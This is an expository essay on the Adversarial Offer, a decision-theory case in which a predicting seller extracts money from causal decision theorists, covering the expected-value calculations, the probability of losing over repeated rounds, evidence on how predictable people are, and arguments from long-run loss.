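# Repeated adversarial offers and long-run loss for causal decision theorists

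## The offer and how the two theories value it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when he is unsure of the outcomes. Most decision theorists hold that he should take the act with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use, and the disagreement matters most when somebody has predicted the choice and arranged the outcomes to suit the prediction. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such an offer. A seller who can predict her customer fairly well sells him boxes at a price that is good according to causal decision theory, probably the most popular theory in the field, and on average he loses money. If she keeps repeating the offer, his losses should grow. It is disputed whether those losses would discredit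 the theory, and whether a competent follower of the theory would keep buying.

### Newcomb's problem

The two main theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that he would take both. EDT values an act by the outcomes the agent should expect given that he performs it. For an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction, taking only the opaque box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $51,000, so EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. CDT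 values an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed the agent's beliefs about everything the act cannot affect. The choice cannot affect what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is there, so CDT recommends taking both.

Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, then argues for the causal side. People who take one box do end up richer, but causal decision theorists reply that the choice isn't what makes them richer. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers a comparison: people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that flying business class would make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxer was lucky in the boxes he faced, and he would have had $1,000 more if he had taken both.

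In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist goes home with $1,000 when he might have had a million, but he never loses anything. Nobody can easily use the problem to take his money, since he expects the opaque box to be empty and would pay no more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which he hands over money he could have kept by walking away, which they thought would be harder to excuse. Any theory will earn less than some rival in a problem that pays people for following the rival, so earning less than the maximum proves little. A voluntary loss counts more against a theory, and it also gives other people a motive to set up the situation, which nobody has in Newcomb's problem.

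### The terms of the offer

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither, and buying neither costs nothing. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer knows all of these rules and is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average amount of money he would get, not how much it could vary. He also has no coin or other randomizing device whose result the seller could not predict. This condition keeps him predictable, and some defenders of CDT would like to drop it.

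The buyer's net gain depends on what he does and on what the seller predicted:

| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

At least one box is full in every column. A prediction that he will buy B1 leaves B2 full, a prediction that he will buy B2 leaves B1 full, and a prediction that he will refuse leaves both full. The causal case for buying depends entirely on this.

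### The conditional expectation

Suppose the buyer takes B1. Given that he does so, the probability is 0.75 that the seller predicted it, in which case the box is empty. With probability 0.25 she predicted something else. It makes no difference whether she expected him to take B2 or to refuse, since B1 holds $3 in either case. The conditional expectation of the purchase, computed with probabilities updated on the purchase itself, is therefore

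0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

The same goes for B2. Refusing is worth $0, so EDT recommends refusing. The seller receives $1 for each box she sells and pays out 75 cents on average, so she gains an average of 25 cents per sale.

### The causal expectation

CDT requires a different probability. Neal quotes the philosopher David Lewis, one of the theory's founders, as saying that the definition of utility must use the agent's unconditional credences (degrees of belief) about how outcomes depend on his acts, not credences conditional on the act itself. The buyer should therefore estimate how likely each box, B1 and B2, is to contain $3 before he takes his own choice into account as evidence.

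Oesterheld and Conitzer show that at least one of the answers must favor buying, whatever he believes about the prediction. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller predicted B1, p₂ his probability that she predicted B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. These cover all the possibilities, so

p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1.

B1 is full unless she predicted B1, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. B2 is full unless she predicted B2, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₁. Adding the two gives

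(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be smaller than 1/2. Hence at least one of the boxes is full with probability 1/2 or more, and the causal expectation of buying that box is at least

1/2 × $3 − $1 = +$0.50.

Refusing is still worth $0, so CDT recommends a purchase.

Being more suspicious of the seller gives the buyer no reason to refuse, because whatever he believes about her prediction, the causal expectation of buying the better box is at least $0.50. It is lowest when he is sure that she expects him to buy but has no idea which box she predicted. Then p₁ and p₂ are both 1/2, and buying either box is worth $0.50. If he thinks it 80% likely that she predicted B1 and 20% likely that she predicted B2, the causal expectation of buying B1 falls to −$0.40, but that of buying B2 rises to $1.40. If he is sure that she predicted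 a refusal, he must believe that both boxes are full and that buying either would gain him $2.

### How one set of beliefs yields both figures

It would be a mistake to suppose that the causal buyer doubts the seller's skill, or has got his sums wrong. He accepts the figure of 0.75 just as the evidentialist does. Imagine that he is certain to buy, thinks himself equally likely to take either box, and believes that when the seller errs she names the other box. His credences are then as follows:

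| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| He buys B2 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

B1 is full when the seller predicted B2, and the right-hand column adds up to 0.5, which is the probability CDT uses. EDT uses the probability that B1 is full given that he buys it, which is 0.125 divided by 0.5, or one in four. The causal figure is higher because it also counts the cases in which he doesn't buy B1, where the box is full three times in four. An evidentialist will say that those cases are irrelevant to someone deciding whether to buy B1. The causal decision theorist answers that the box already either contains the money or doesn't, and buying it does not change that.

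We can also describe the difference as one between two ways of supposing something. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates them with the hypothesis that Nazi Germany succeeded in building nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what *would have* happened if it had, we probably conclude that Hitler would have used them. If we instead add the hypothesis to what we already know, including the fact that Germany never used such weapons, we infer that something such as sabotage prevented their use. EDT evaluates a purchase in the second way. The buyer adds the supposition that he buys B1 to his beliefs and infers that the seller probably predicted it. CDT evaluates the purchase in the first way, by asking what would happen if he bought the box, with yesterday's events unchanged.

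Once the causal buyer has paid for B1, he treats his purchase as evidence like any other fact and concludes that the box is empty with probability 0.75. He valued the box at $1.50 or more just before buying it, but now values it at 75 cents and would gladly sell it back for 80 cents. He has learned nothing in the meantime except what he chose to do, and he could have foreseen the change of mind before he paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer rightly emphasize this change, which means that the buyer's original valuation conflicts with his own later one as well as with the evidentialist's.

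Some causal decision theorists would not accept that their theory recommends buying. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz points out that the argument applies to a version of CDT that uses the credences an agent has before deliberating. He prefers a version that requires an act to look best at the moment of choice, a requirement close to ratifiability. No purchase meets this requirement. For now, "CDT" means the version that recommends buying.

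The seller does not need to predict very accurately. With $3 in each box she fills, she profits if her accuracy is above two thirds, and with a smaller sum she can profit at much lower accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that a seller who is right with probability 1/2 + ε can profit by using any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At an accuracy of 0.55, the upper limit is about $2.22. If she uses $2.10, buying at least one of the boxes still has a causal expected gain of at least 5 cents, and she makes an average of 5.5 cents per sale. Some version of the scheme therefore works whenever she can predict the buyer's choice better than chance.

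### Expected losses and sure losses

A single round does not guarantee that the buyer will lose. One purchase in four gains him $2, and the other three cost him $1 each, so he loses an average of 25 cents per purchase. A Dutch book, by contrast, is a set of transactions that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee him a loss in every possible case. Philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue that an agent's beliefs or choices are defective.

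Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a sure loss is a more convincing objection to CDT than an expected loss, because the two theories disagree about what "expectation" should mean. The buyer loses 25 cents in expectation if the calculation uses conditional probabilities, but by his own causal calculation he expected to gain at least 50 cents. A defender of CDT may insist that the causal figure should guide action, and there are formal arguments for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports a result by Andrew Bacon that only following CDT maximizes the expectation of actual value, which Bacon takes to be the basic quantity for guiding action. Someone persuaded by this will not be much troubled by a loss that appears only when the expectation is calculated with conditional probabilities.

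Causal decision theorists can also arrive at the evidentialists' figure of −$0.25. An outside observer who subscribed to CDT would assign that value to a stranger's purchase, and a causal decision theorist assigns it to his own purchase when he thinks about it a day ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this in a second scenario. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot bind himself to refuse on Tuesday, and he knows that he will buy a box if the offer comes. On Monday he treats Tuesday's purchase like any other uncertain event and expects to lose 25 cents by it, so he pays the 20 cents. This guarantees a loss that he could have avoided by turning down both offers.

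However, the argument needs two decisions on different days. A critic may reply that the buyer's perspective changes between Monday and Tuesday, and that each decision is correct from the perspective he has when he makes it. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not think this reply succeeds, but they advise caution in judging a theory by decisions spread over time. Making the seller infallible would also guarantee a loss, since every purchase would lose the buyer exactly a dollar, but the case would then depend on a predictor who never errs.

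Repeating the original offer promises a nearly as strong result without either device. The seller is still right three times in four, and the buyer faces the same two boxes each round. If he keeps buying and her successes are not too strongly correlated across rounds, the law of large numbers should bring his average result close to a loss of 25 cents per purchase. An overall loss is then nearly certain. Its probability approaches 1 as rounds are added but stays below 1, because he might by luck find $3 every time. This appeals to critics of CDT because both sides can count the money lost, even if they disagree about what "expectation" means.

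### Sealed, fresh and play-based predictions

If the seller repeats the offer, we also need to specify when she makes her predictions and what she bases them on. Work on Newcomb's problem seldom addresses this because it usually concerns a single choice. Neal explicitly requires that participants have no motive to act so as to influence future predictions about them, which in practice probably means that nobody takes part twice. Under at least some arrangements, a repeated offer can give the buyer such a motive.

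With sealed predictions, the seller predicts every round before the first one begins. For example, she might fill a thousand pairs of boxes, lock them all in a warehouse, and then bring out one pair a day. Nothing the buyer does can affect what is in the boxes still to come.

With fresh predictions, the seller inspects the buyer shortly before each round, perhaps with a brain scanner, and bases the prediction on the buyer's current condition. The buyer's choice in the fifth round cannot affect that round's boxes. But if his dispositions have changed by the next inspection, the boxes in the sixth round may differ as a result. Oesterheld and Conitzer note a parallel in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends committing to one box before the predictor's scan, and even paying to do so, but recommends taking both boxes once the scan is over.

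With play-based predictions, the seller predicts each choice from the buyer's earlier choices. This is the most familiar arrangement, since computer programs that play rock-paper-scissors against people already work in roughly this way. They guess a player's next move from past moves and data from other players. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. Such a seller uses every purchase and every refusal as data for later rounds.

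In the older debate, *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2005) already claims that repetition can change the right answer. It treats the puzzle as a game between the agent and the predictor, and concludes that the agent should take both boxes if they play once but only one if they play an indefinite number of times. This kind of reasoning can apply when a choice made now can influence how the other party acts later, but not when all the boxes are already in the warehouse. Whether a causal buyer could have reason to pass up a purchase for the sake of later rounds therefore depends on how the seller makes her predictions.

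## How repetition makes the loss nearly certain

Suppose the buyer takes one box in every round, whatever happened before, and the seller's accuracy stays at 0.75. The buyer loses an average of 25 cents per round, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results scatter around their average) of about $1.30. Because the standard deviation is about five times the average loss, one or even ten rounds are too few to show that loss reliably. Over a thousand rounds, the good and bad luck mostly cancel out, while the average loss of 25 cents per round accumulates.

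### The law of large numbers

The precise form of this claim is the weak law of large numbers. Let μ be the expected result of one round, and suppose the rounds are independent, meaning that the results of some give no information about the others. Then for any margin δ > 0, the probability that the average result over n rounds differs from μ by more than δ approaches 0 as n grows. This happens because the standard deviation of the average is that of a single round divided by √n. It is $1.30 for one round, 13 cents for 100 rounds and about 4 cents for 1,000. After 1,000 rounds, an average of zero is six standard deviations above μ.

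In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a one-boxer named Erica use this law in an argument with a two-boxer named Chloe. Erica thinks the long run matters because it lets her foresee the result of her choice with as much certainty as she likes. Chloe points out, and Erica agrees, that if one-boxing in the first round caused the predictor to expect one-boxing in the second, the choice would have an extra consequence and the later rounds would no longer repeat the original problem. Without such an influence, the predictor might as well make all her predictions before the first round. Sealed predictions like these therefore give the purest repetition of the Adversarial Offer. The arithmetic of the loss, however, applies equally to fresh and play-based predictions, provided that the buyer keeps buying and the seller keeps predicting him well enough.

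### The chance of being ahead

Each box costs $1 and a full one returns $3, so the buyer is ahead only if he has found money in more than a third of the boxes he bought. If the rounds are independent, the number of full boxes follows the binomial distribution with probability 0.25 per round, which gives these figures:

| Rounds | Expected total | Full boxes needed to be ahead | Chance of being ahead |
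|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.25 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | −$2.50 | 4 | 22% |
| 100 | −$25 | 34 | 3% |
| 1,000 | −$250 | 334 | about two in a billion |

In all four cases, if the buyer is not ahead he is behind, because he can break even only when the number of rounds is a multiple of three. His chance of being ahead hardly changes over the first ten rounds, and after a hundred rounds about one buyer in 36 would still show a profit. The loss becomes nearly certain only after several hundred rounds.

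Repetition never makes the loss certain. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.75, the buyer finds $3 in all n boxes with probability 0.25ⁿ, which is tiny for large n but never zero.

### Rounds that depend on one another

The table assumes independent rounds, which a real seller might not provide. She might predict better after a long series of purchases, or worse after a day off. A bound due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding covers many such cases. If each result lies within a range of width w and the expected loss per round is m, the probability of being level or ahead after n rounds is at most exp(−2nm²/w²). The buyer's results run from −$1 to +$2, so w is 3, and m is 0.25. The bound is therefore

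exp(−n/72).

After 1,000 rounds this comes to less than one in a million. It is cruder than the exact calculation (after 100 rounds it gives 25%, against 3% in the table), but it does not require the rounds to be independent. It requires only that the seller's accuracy in each round is at least 0.75 given everything that happened in earlier rounds.

Let S be the buyer's running total in dollars, and consider exp(S/9), which equals 1 before the first round. A gain of $2 multiplies it by about 1.249, and a loss of $1 multiplies it by about 0.895. If the seller is right with probability 0.75, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.249 + 0.75 × 0.895, or about 0.983, which is slightly below exp(−1/72). If she is right more often, the average is lower still. So whatever happened in earlier rounds, each new round multiplies the expected value of exp(S/9) by at most exp(−1/72), and after n rounds the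 expected value is at most exp(−n/72). Since exp(S/9) is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the buyer is level or ahead, the probability that the buyer is level or ahead after n rounds is also at most exp(−n/72).

The percentages in the table are also still upper limits under this condition. If the chance of a full box never rises above one in four, whatever happened before, the buyer is no more likely to get at least 334 full boxes out of 1,000 than if the chance were always one in four.

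### Uncertain accuracy

This condition is stronger than what a single round requires. For one round, the buyer and the seller need to know only that the seller's prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. For a thousand rounds, it also matters whether she is right three times in four in the long run, or whether 0.75 is an average over different kinds of seller she might be.

Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that she is always right and that she is right only half the time. The probability that she predicts the first round correctly is

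0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

so every first-round figure stays the same. EDT still values a purchase at −$0.25, and CDT still values the better box at $0.50 or more. Over 1,000 rounds, however, he either loses exactly $1,000 to an infallible seller or gains about $500 from one who might as well be tossing a coin. His expected total is still −$250, but the probability that he ends up behind is only about 1/2, and adding more rounds will not raise it.

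The law of large numbers does not apply across these two possibilities because the rounds are no longer independent. A full box in the first round proves that the seller is fallible, which raises the chance of a full box in every later round. Hoeffding's bound also fails, since her accuracy after that first full box is 0.5. The law still holds within each possibility, but the average converges to a different value in each.

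With $3 in each full box, the buyer breaks even when the seller is right two thirds of the time. If her accuracy has some fixed but unknown value, the chance that he loses in the long run approaches the probability that this value is above 2/3. An average accuracy of 0.75 does not guarantee that this probability is high. If she is infallible with probability 0.26 and otherwise right 66.2% of the time, her average accuracy is still 0.75 and the expected loss is still 25 cents a round. But the buyer then has a 74% chance of coming out slightly ahead if the run is long enough. If he is instead sure that her accuracy is either 0.70 or 0.80, he will almost certainly lose either way.

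Correlation between rounds can also defeat the inference when everyone knows how accurate the seller is. Suppose she inspects the buyer once, predicts which box he will always choose, and fills every pair of boxes accordingly. If he does always choose the same box, she is right in every round or wrong in every round. Over a thousand rounds, he loses $1,000 with probability 0.75 and gains $2,000 with probability 0.25, just as if he had played a single round with the stakes multiplied by a thousand.

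Anyone who argues from the long-run loss must therefore add an assumption to the original offer. The simplest is that the seller's accuracy is known to stay above two thirds whatever happens in the earlier rounds. This is modest, and a long record of her dealings with similar buyers could support it, but it does not follow from the single probability of 0.75.

### Profiting from weak predictions

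For a seller who cannot reach two thirds, the range of profitable sums that Oesterheld and Conitzer give follows from two conditions. Let x be the amount in each full box and let her accuracy be 1/2 + ε when the buyer makes a purchase. He finds money with probability 1/2 − ε, so she profits on average if

(1/2 − ε)x < 1, which means x < 2/(1 − 2ε).

The causal buyer must also want to buy. At least one box is full with probability 1/2 or more by his own estimate, so a purchase is certain to attract him if

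x/2 − 1 > 0, which means x > 2.

These limits leave a gap whenever ε is above zero. A seller who knows that the customer will buy is right half the time if she picks a box at random, so she needs only a small advantage over chance.

A small advantage takes longer to show. If the seller has an accuracy of 0.55 and puts $2.10 in each box he fills, the buyer loses an average of 5.5 cents a round, with a standard deviation of about $1.04. The buyer has roughly a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, a 5% chance after 1,000, and less than a one in ten million chance after 10,000. A small average loss requires many rounds because the number needed in Hoeffding's bound grows with the inverse square of that loss.

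The seller can increase her profit per sale by lowering the amount in the boxes to just over $2, which is still enough to tempt the buyer. If she uses $2.01, he loses about 9.5 cents a round on average, and his chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds drops to about 0.1%. He still buys because he expects to gain at least half a cent each round.

### How predictable people are

The weak version of the scheme matters little unless someone can guess people's choices better than chance. Some evidence that this is possible comes from matching pennies, a children's game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A buyer in the Adversarial Offer is much like the player who wins if the choices differ, except that he may also refuse to play.

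In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, engineers at Bell Laboratories, each built a machine to play the matching side of matching pennies against their colleagues. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how they worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations by whether it had won or lost each of the last two plays and whether it had repeated or changed its choice between them. For each situation it kept a count from −3 to +3 that tracked whether repeating or changing would have won in the past. It followed the count if it had won its last two plays in that situation, followed it with probability 3/4 if it had won one of them, and chose at random if it had lost both.

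Shannon's machine was simpler. It used the same eight situations, but described them from the opponent's side. If a player had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. Shannon explained this rule in a memo quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023).

According to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is only 53.3%, but random guessing would do as well in fewer than one in ten billion runs of that length. Shannon's machine is often quoted as winning by about 55 to 45, but its opponent was Hagelbarger's machine, not a person. Breazu and colleagues simulated that contest and obtained an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 plays. The result is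 good evidence that one machine can exploit patterns in another's play, but it doesn't measure how predictable people are.

Later programs have done better against people. The 2019 paper's own program, which continually revises a model of how its opponent reasons, beat 27 of 30 volunteers. The rock-paper-scissors program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention won 61% more rounds than it lost, or about 62% of those that were not drawn. Such programs could exploit patterns like those found in an experiment covered in Discover's *Study finds that most people suck at rock paper scissors*, where players chose rock a little too often and tended to repeat a winning choice and switch after a loss or a draw.

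In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020), the best predictors averaged about 64% accuracy on two-symbol sequences, even though the subjects were told to be random. Showing subjects their running gains and losses did not clearly change how well they randomized. But a few subjects were so close to random that no predictor did better than chance.

These records support the weak version of the scheme but not the version with $3 boxes, which requires an accuracy above two thirds. If Hagelbarger's machine had sold boxes containing $3 to the same players, with the same successes and failures, it would have taken in $9,795 and paid out $13,731. With $2.05 in the boxes, it would have paid out $9,383 and made $412. A seller who is right 64% of the time could put in $2.50 and make 10 cents a sale on average. With the same boxes, she would lose about 25 cents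 a sale to the rare people who choose almost at random, so she would need to avoid selling to them.

The seller would also have to keep her method secret from the buyers. *Predicting and generating time series by neural networks* describes a perceptron, a very simple neural network, that predicts a person's next choice from the last few. It succeeds with people who choose naturally, but fails completely against someone who works out its rule, calculates its prediction and does the opposite. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller knows its source code, she can predict its choices perfectly.

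The machines need a record of earlier play, but a seller can sometimes do without one. In *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, Poundstone recounts how the psychologist Louis Goodfellow explained some apparent successes of telepathy on an American radio program in 1937 by the regular patterns in listeners' guesses. When Goodfellow asked volunteers to invent a sequence of five heads or tails, 78% began with heads. The preference was weaker for two other pairs of words, with 66% starting with "light" rather than "dark" and 52% with "white" rather than "black."

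A seller might repeat the offer across many people instead of many rounds. She could label the boxes "heads" and "tails," leave "heads" empty, and sell one box to each of a thousand strangers. If 78% of them chose "heads," as Goodfellow's volunteers did with nothing at stake, the buyers would lose an average of 34 cents each. The group's loss would be nearly certain, even though 22% of the buyers would gain $2 each. The scheme would fail if the buyers learned her rule, because a causal decision theorist who knows that "heads" is empty will take "tails."

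### A game that ends at the first win

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a different repeated game, in which the number of rounds depends on the predictions. In each round the player says "zero," says "one," or leaves. If he leaves, the game ends and he loses nothing more. If he names the number the predictor predicted, he loses 1 unit and the game continues. If he names the other number, he gains 3 units and the game ends.

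A causal player reasons here much as he does about the boxes. He must think at least one of the two numbers is at least 50% likely to differ from the prediction. Considering this round alone, he expects to gain at least 1 by naming that number (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1). Leaving is worth 0, so he plays. Armstrong adds that such a player can never learn how well the predictor predicts him.

Let a be the predictor's accuracy, the same in every round, and let E be the expected total for someone who always plays on. With probability 1 − a he gains 3 and stops. With probability a he loses 1 and is back where he started. Hence

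E = 3(1 − a) + a(E − 1), which gives E = 3 − a/(1 − a).

He loses an average of a/(1 − a) times before he wins, where a is the predictor's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.75, he loses 1 unit three times on average and then wins 3 units, for an average total of 0. At 0.99, he loses 99 times on average, and the average total is −96. Against a perfect predictor, he never wins and loses 1 unit every round.

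Individual games can differ widely from the average. At 0.75 the player has a 58% chance of finishing ahead, which happens if he wins within three rounds, and a 32% chance of finishing behind. At 0.99 he finishes behind in 96% of games, and he loses 65 units or more in about half of all games. A run of box purchases becomes more predictable as it gets longer, but a single game does not, because its length depends on luck. The law of large numbers would apply to a player who played many complete games.

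The causal player's value of +1 also leaves out the later rounds. A correct prediction causes the game to continue, so CDT ought to count those rounds among the consequences of playing. Let V be the total he expects from them. If he thinks both predictions equally likely, playing now is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (V − 1), or 1 + V/2. When the accuracy is 0.99 and he expects to play until he wins, V is −96 and playing is worth −47, so he should leave at once. If he expects to leave in the next round, V is 0 and playing now looks worth +1 again. The endless loss therefore requires a player who considers each round in isolation, or who keeps expecting to stop after one more try. The repeated Adversarial Offer avoids this complication when the predictions are sealed, because his current choice affects neither whether the next pair of boxes arrives nor what is in them.

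### The buyer's own forecast

The causal buyer might seem able to dispute the table of chances. If he values every purchase at $0.50 or more, the law of large numbers seems to imply that he should expect a profit of at least $500 over 1,000 rounds.

Gallow's Chloe makes this kind of mistake in another game. A predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects Chloe not to open, and she is right 80% of the time. Chloe plans to open each door half the time. She reasons that the money will also be behind each door half the time, so she expects to average $50. Erica points out that Chloe will open the door with the money only 20% of the time, so her average will be $20. Chloe could average $50 only if her choices were uncorrelated with where the money is, and then the predictor would not be reliable.

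The boxes work the same way. For the buyer to gain an average of $0.50 per purchase, half the boxes he buys would have to be full, so the seller would have to be right only half the time. But the buyer accepts that only a quarter of the boxes he buys will be full, and the law of large numbers applies to those boxes. The causal expectation of $0.50 is what he expects a purchase would bring him given his present uncertainty about the contents.

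Before the run begins, the buyer can make the same forecast as an onlooker, just as he could the day before a single sale. If he expects to buy once a day for 1,000 days and thinks the seller's predictions will be right three times in four throughout, he forecasts a total loss of $250 and may even pay to avoid the offer.

His valuation of each purchase changes just before he makes it. In round 600 he values that day's better box at $0.50 or more, while still expecting to lose $0.25 on each of the 400 purchases to follow. The next day he makes the same exception for round 601. If he wrote down his valuation just before every purchase, the entries would add up to at least $500, though he had forecast a loss of $250 before the first round.

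## The view that long-run loss shows each purchase to be irrational

On the morning of the first sale, the buyer forecasts a loss of about $250 over the next thousand days. He also knows that he could avoid it by refusing each day, which costs nothing. Critics of CDT can turn these two facts into an argument that does not begin from the evidentialist's definition of expectation:

1. A buyer who follows CDT in every round is nearly certain to lose money overall.
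2. He knows this beforehand, and he could refuse at no cost in every round.
3. It is irrational to choose in a way that knowingly accepts a near-certain loss when refusing is free.
4. If a choice is rational once, it is rational each time the same choice recurs.

Therefore, buying a box is irrational even once.

The first three premises imply that buying in every round is an irrational way to choose. If a single purchase were rational, then by premise 4 every purchase in the run would be rational, and it is hard to see how a run of rational purchases could be irrational. So the single purchase must be irrational.

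The chances of loss calculated earlier support premise 1, as long as the seller's accuracy stays above two thirds. Premise 4 is easiest to apply when the predictions are sealed, because then today's purchase cannot affect tomorrow's boxes. Most of the dispute is about premises 3 and 4.

### Who appeals to the long run

Gallow's one-boxer, Erica, uses premise 4 in Newcomb's problem. Her predictor is right 90% of the time, so one-boxers average $900,000 a round and two-boxers $101,000. She reasons that whatever is rational once is rational repeatedly, so she can judge an uncertain choice by the nearly certain result of making it many times. She counts two choices as the same when the agent has the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires in both. A sealed run can meet this condition if the buyer knows the seller's accuracy from the start and the seller's past predictions reveal no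 pattern he could use.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed points out that both sides of the debate expect one-boxers to do better on average, and concludes that CDT recommends an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), likewise base the challenge to CDT on returns that people can know in advance. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, notes that Ahmed's evidence comes from imagined repetitions of Newcomb's problem. Ahmed thinks this evidence should outweigh the causalist's judgment about what the agent would have received by choosing differently. Schwarz disagrees, because he thinks practical rationality consists in making the best of one's situation.

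A higher average is weak evidence for a theory by itself. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, points out that for almost any two theories, someone can devise a case in which one does better on average than the other. Premises 2 and 3 of Ahmed's argument add that the agent loses money he could have kept.

Armstrong argues from repetition more directly. He designed his game of "zero," "one" and "leave" because many people do not accept that CDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem, and he wanted a case where its behavior was more clearly bad. His causal player keeps losing to the predictor, although he could leave. Casper's *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar game with two boxes. Before each round, a predictor with access to the player's source code puts −$1 in the box she expects him to choose and $3 in the other. Casper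 says that a CDT player will keep playing although he loses every round, because he fails to consider the predictor's model of him.

That diagnosis does not fit the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, who accepts that the seller is accurate and so has not overlooked that fact. To show that he is irrational, a critic has to show that CDT is wrong not to count his own choice as evidence.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer, which has a single round, a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and their second scenario adds only one earlier decision. Their argument therefore does not depend on repetition, and rejecting premise 4 would not affect it. The long-run argument is for someone who is unmoved by a loss of 25 cents in conditional expectation but might be troubled by a loss that he himself regards as nearly certain.

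### Losing money and earning less

If the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem is criticized for being poorer, he can reply that one-boxing would have left him poorer still. If the predictor had filled a thousand pairs of boxes before the first round, taking only one box from each of those pairs would have cost him $1,000,000.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer cannot defend himself in quite this way. Suppose that after a thousand rounds he has lost $250. Refusing every box would have left him $250 better off, even by the causalist's own method of comparison, which holds the contents of the boxes fixed. This is the main reason for treating a voluntary loss as worse than a forgone gain. The buyer may still reply that he could not have known which purchases would lose money, and that buying the other box would usually have been better than refusing.

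The possibility of profit also makes the problem harder to dismiss. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider someone who thinks one-boxing is rational but sticks with CDT because people are unlikely to face Newcomb's problem in practice. If he is right, the mistake costs him almost nothing. Staging the problem is also expensive, since Erica's predictor would have to give each two-boxer an average of $101,000 and would receive nothing. The seller of the Adversarial Offer, however, makes a profit, so if she learned that someone followed CDT, she would have a reason to seek him out.

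Repetition strengthens this motive. The 25 cents the seller expects to make from one sale would hardly cover the cost of inspecting the buyer, but over a thousand sales she is nearly certain to come out ahead, which is attractive even if she isn't fond of gambling.

The seller's motive for targeting the buyer does not alone prove that he chooses badly. Burglars have a motive to target people who own jewelry, but that does not make it irrational to own jewelry. Jewelry owners presumably get something that makes up for the risk, so the comparison fails if the buyer gets nothing from his policy that makes up for his losses. Whether he gets anything depends on how we value the purchases, and we cannot determine that from the seller's motive.

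### When a near-certain loss is worth accepting

As it stands, premise 3 is false. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $3 million. Someone who buys a thousand independent tickets has a 99.9% chance of losing his $1,000. But the expected payout from all thousand tickets is $3,000, so a risk-neutral person would buy them. He knowingly accepts a near-certain loss, although refusing is free, because the rare win is large enough to justify it.

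The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), warned against reasoning from near-certainty in this way. At lunch, he had offered some colleagues a bet in which each could name a side of a coin, then win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it did not. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain. But he said he would gladly take a hundred such bets, because the law of large numbers would make him virtually sure to come out ahead. Stefánsson calculates in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about one chance in 2,300 of losing money overall.

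Samuelson called this a fallacy. Taking all hundred bets makes a loss less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility has to weigh the utility of every outcome by its probability, not just consider how likely he is to finish ahead. Samuelson proved that if such a person would refuse a certain bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way, he should also refuse any finite series of independent bets of that kind.

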